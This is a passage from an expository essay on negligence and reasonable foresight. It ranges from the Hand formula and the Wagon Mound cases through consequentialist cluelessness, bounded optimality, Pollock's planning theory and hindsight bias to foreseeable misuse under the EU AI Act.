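Suppose a precaution costs 2,000 and would remove a 1% risk of losing 500,000. The expected loss is 5,000, so the owner must take the precaution. At a risk of 0.4%, the expected loss equals the cost of the precaution, and below that he may leave it out. If the precaution only cuts the risk from 1% to 0.7%, it saves 1,500 on average, less than it costs. P should therefore be the amount by which the precaution reduces the risk.

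Hand reasoned about the *Anna C* without assigning numbers. He said that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes. He held only that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours in daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking but none of the loss from the collision, because the bargee could not have prevented the collision loss.

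The formula fits the other two cases reasonably well. At the cricket ground P was tiny, and on the *Wagon Mound* B was zero or less, so even a small P was enough to require the precaution. But the Privy Council first set aside risks that a reasonable person would dismiss as far-fetched. The formula has no such minimum, so taken literally it would require any precaution that imposes no burden, however small the risk.

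### Whose estimate of the risk

The formula doesn't specify whose estimate of P to use. Suppose the engineer believes the chance of a fire is 0.1%, while a well-qualified engineer would have put it at 1%. If the possible loss is 500,000 and the precaution costs 2,000, the formula excuses him on his own estimate but not on the well-qualified engineer's.

The Privy Council used the second kind of estimate, asking what a reasonable person with the knowledge and experience expected of a chief engineer would have realised. An engineer who never thought about fire is therefore no less to blame than one who thought about it and did nothing, but he isn't expected to know what a research chemist would know. The court concluded that the ship's engineer should have known that such oil could burn on water, and probably that it had done so before.

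Under this standard, a person's job determines how much he has to foresee. If a company puts a two-step planner in a job where a competent person would look ten steps ahead, the planner's short horizon does not excuse the company.

The standard also changes over time. In *Sharp v. Powell* (1872), a servant washed a van in the street during a severe frost. A blocked grating kept the water from draining, so it spread and froze, and a horse slipped on the ice and broke its leg. The court held that the employer was not liable, because nobody could have expected the servant to foresee this. In 1966, the Privy Council suggested that a modern court might expect the servant to be more observant.

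### When there is a duty to look further ahead

A person may estimate a risk poorly because he did not look into it. The same comparison of costs can help decide whether he should have.

Suppose the owner from the example thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk of an accident is only 0.1%, and a 20% chance that it is 1.5%. His average estimate is 0.38%, which gives an expected loss of 1,900. A precaution that costs 2,000 does not seem worthwhile. But an inspection that costs 300 would tell him which risk he faces. He could then accept an expected loss of 500 in the first case and pay for the precaution in the second. His average cost would be

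300 + 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 1,100,

which is 800 less than if he did nothing. He would be right to leave out the precaution on his present estimate, but wrong to rely on that estimate. If the inspection cost more than 1,100, he would do better without it. This is the same reasoning that told the owner of the valley to wait for information before building a dam.

Courts seldom calculate like this, but warning signs play a similar part in their decisions. The Second Circuit found fault with leaving a barge unattended after storm warnings, but in another case it excused a bargee who was away for the night when a storm arose, apparently because he had no sign of danger when he left. A warning increases the chance that further investigation will change the decision.

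When the manager at Morts Dock saw a danger, he looked further by stopping work and asking someone who should have known more about oil. If that was enough, he acted reasonably even though the advice turned out to be wrong. The Privy Council never had to decide whether he had, because the shipowners were not responsible for him.

### Expected value and cluelessness

Philosophers disagree about whether an action is right because it has the best consequences or because it has the best prospects. In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Jackson (1991) defended the second view with a case about a doctor and three drugs. Drug A would relieve a patient's skin complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which.

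Suppose relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −1,000. Drug A is worth 8, and each of the others is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (−1,000) = −495

on average. The doctor should obviously prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would have a better outcome. If she prescribes B and the patient recovers, she has still acted recklessly. This supports judging her ex ante. A defender of the other view can reply that A is the wrong drug but that she deserves no blame for choosing it. This keeps the outcome as the measure of what is right, but it makes that measure useless to the doctor when she has to choose.

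Judging an action by its outcome also requires comparing that outcome with what would have followed from other actions, which hindsight often does not reveal. Hajek points out in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals* that only the action a person performs has any actual consequences, so its consequences are trivially both the best and the worst of the actual ones.

James Lenman made a broader objection in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and Hitler is one of her distant descendants. Even minor actions can affect when people meet and have children, and so who is born in every later generation. These effects are probably far larger than those anyone can foresee. If the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, people hardly ever know which action is right.

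Lenman objects to the natural reply that unforeseeable effects cancel out on average, so that only the foreseeable ones matter. He argues that not knowing which of two possibilities is more likely is not a good reason to treat them as equally likely. He also argues that the foreseeable effects are such a small part of the total that they give only a weak reason to act to someone who cares about total consequences.

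Hilary Greaves answers part of this objection in *Cluelessness* (2016) by separating two kinds of case. In simple cluelessness, a person has no more reason to expect good distant effects from one action than from another. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping. Every such story has an equally plausible opposite. If the direct benefit of helping is worth 1, and helping has the same tiny chance of later doing a million units of good as of doing a million units of harm, its expected value is still 1. Greaves argues that equal probabilities are reasonable here.

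In complex cluelessness, a person has specific reasons to expect both good and bad distant effects, and these reasons are not symmetrical. For example, a charity that prevents deaths from malaria may also change the size of the population, which may be good in some ways and bad in others. Suppose the direct benefit is worth 10 and the later effects are worth anything from −50 to +80, depending on which defensible assumptions one makes. The expected value then lies between −40 and +90, and the evidence does not determine where. Greaves does not claim that her answer to the simple cases settles the complex ones.

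Negligence law largely avoids the problem, because it makes people pay only for kinds of harm that a reasonable person should have foreseen. A court would not consider, for example, whether the fire in Sydney changed who was born in 1980. This rule limits liability but does not determine which action is best. In simple cases, the foreseeable effects largely settle both liability and the best action. In complex cases, someone may have no legal liability and still not know what he ought to do.

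### Bounded optimality

Expected value is still a demanding standard for an agent that cannot work out all the probabilities in time. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compared four standards of rationality:

- Perfect rationality requires the agent always to take the action with the highest expected value, given what it has observed. No real agent can do this in a non-trivial environment, because working out the action takes time.
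- Calculative rationality requires it to arrive eventually at the action that was best when it began to think. A chess program could meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.
- Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. But working out how much to think also takes time, and may be harder than the original decision.
- Bounded optimality requires the agent to run the best program for its machine and its environment.

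The last standard judges programs instead of single actions. Suppose a game-playing machine has one second per move, and its program plays well in 90 of 100 kinds of position. If every change that fixes one of the other ten makes the program worse overall, its mistakes in those ten are not faults. A bad program gets no credit for happening to find a good move. Russell and Subramanian compare this to a shift in moral philosophy from judging individual acts to judging general policies.

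Under bounded optimality, responsibility falls mostly on the designer, who chooses the program. For the two-step planner at the two doors, we ask whether another program could have chosen better in the same time. For the *Wagon Mound*, we ask what routine suits an engineer with limited attention. The best routine might miss a brief leak, but it would be unlikely to miss one that lasted long enough to cover much of a bay.

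Russell and Subramanian constructed programs that provably meet the standard for a simple class of machines, and illustrated this with an automated mail-sorting facility. They also proposed a weaker version. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, once the problems are complex enough.

The computer scientist Das supports bounded optimality as a goal but identifies two difficulties. It is not obvious which set of problems the program should be judged on, and finding the best program is typically intractable even when the set is known. An evaluator can therefore rarely prove that an agent is bounded-optimal, but she can show that it isn't by finding a better program for the same machine and tasks. Plaintiffs in negligence cases often argue in the same way, by pointing to a precaution that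 the defendant could have taken.

### Pollock's case against ranking single plans

The philosopher John Pollock doubted that an agent could be expected to find a best plan. In *Against Optimality*, he argues that the rule of choosing the plan with the highest expected value fails because an agent can nearly always extend a plan.

In his example, an office robot has to deliver one copy of a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to the first office is worth 10, delivering it to the second is worth 8, and recharging the battery afterwards is worth 5. Delivering to the first office is worth more than delivering to the second, but less than delivering to the second and then recharging, which is worth 13. Delivering to the first office and then recharging is worth 15, and delivering to the second, recharging and doing another useful errand could be worth more than that. An agent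 that is allowed to adopt a plan only when no competing plan is worth more might never adopt one.

Plans for the agent's whole future would solve this, because nobody can extend them. But Pollock calculates that an agent distinguishing only 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. He cites an estimate that the universe contains 10⁷⁸ elementary particles.

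His alternative is to judge a new plan by what it adds to the plans the agent already has. He calls the combination of those plans the master plan, M. The marginal expected value of adding plan P is

EV(M + P) − EV(M),

where EV is expected value. If the robot starts with no plans, delivering to the first office adds 10. Switching to the second office would then lose 2, and recharging would add 5. The robot therefore delivers to the first office and recharges, without ever comparing all possible plans. A plan may still be a bad addition if it ruins an earlier one, for instance by using up the battery.

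Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, would require an agent to improve its plans whenever it finds a way to do so. He argues that requiring more would be unreasonable, even if a best plan existed. An agent that acts on a good plan is not at fault merely because a better one was possible, but it is at fault if it finds the better plan in time and keeps the old one. Under satisficing, by contrast, an agent sets a threshold and stays with the first plan that meets it.

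This standard is too lenient for an agent that fails to think of an obvious improvement. An engineer who never considers stopping the overflow has not rejected a better plan, because he never found one. Pollock acknowledges that a complete theory must explain how an agent selects the changes it considers. For people, courts in negligence cases supply part of the answer by asking what an alert person in the same job would have noticed.

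### How knowing the outcome affects blame

All these standards require an evaluator to ignore information that the agent could not have had, and people find this difficult. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimate how likely four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but it still influenced their answers, an effect known as hindsight bias.

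Outcome bias is a separate error, which can occur even when the evaluator knows the original probabilities. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate decisions by doctors, patients and gamblers. In one case, a surgeon performed a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. Students rated the decision higher when the patient survived than when he died, although they knew everything relevant that the surgeon knew. The same pattern appeared across five studies, and students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

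Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight bias could affect a negligence case. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and decided whether the city had been negligent. The researchers told participants to require the precaution only if the chance of a flood was above 10%, in line with the Hand formula. Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution was necessary, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent. An instruction designed to counter hindsight bias made no significant difference.

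These were experiments with volunteers, so they do not show how often real courts make the mistake. An outcome can also be legitimate evidence when the judge does not know how a defendant behaved. If careless crews are as common as careful ones but cause five times as many fires, a fire raises the probability that a crew was careless from one half to five sixths. But once the judge knows exactly what the crew did and knew, the fire provides no further evidence of carelessness. The students in Baron and Hershey's studies knew the equivalent facts about the people they judged, so this argument does not justify their ratings.

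The best protection against both biases is evidence from before the outcome. In Sydney, the manager's decision to stop welding shows that at least one person at the wharf feared a fire before it happened, and his decision to restart shows that he came to think it unlikely. Evaluators of artificial agents can get better evidence by saving what the agent observed and computed at each step. They can then show reviewers the record only up to the moment of action, mixed with similar records from runs that ended well. Training on hindsight feedback deliberately shows evaluators what follows the action, which exposes human evaluators to both biases.

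### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers can also specify in advance who must foresee a harm. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

The Act gives most of this duty to the provider, the company or other body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It must also assess the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, take suitable measures against them, and describe in the instructions any foreseeable circumstances that could make the system dangerous. These duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably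 reduce through design, development or technical information.

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and its instructions require a person to review every application. Busy recruiters may well reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The company can easily foresee this breach of its instructions, so a warning alone may not be enough. It might have to design the program so that recruiters must open an application before rejecting it.

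The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its operation. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and stop using the system. A deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. To divide the work sensibly, the deployer needs to know what the system can do. A statement that an agent is competent only for goals up to a certain depth would help the deployer foresee where the agent might fail.

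The Act does not set a probability above which misuse counts as reasonably foreseeable, so regulators and courts will decide case by case, often after something has gone wrong. A provider that recorded its risk assessment beforehand will have better evidence of what it could have known. It must also update the assessment with information from the system's use. A misuse that nobody could have expected at launch becomes foreseeable once users have reported it, and the provider must then take it into account.
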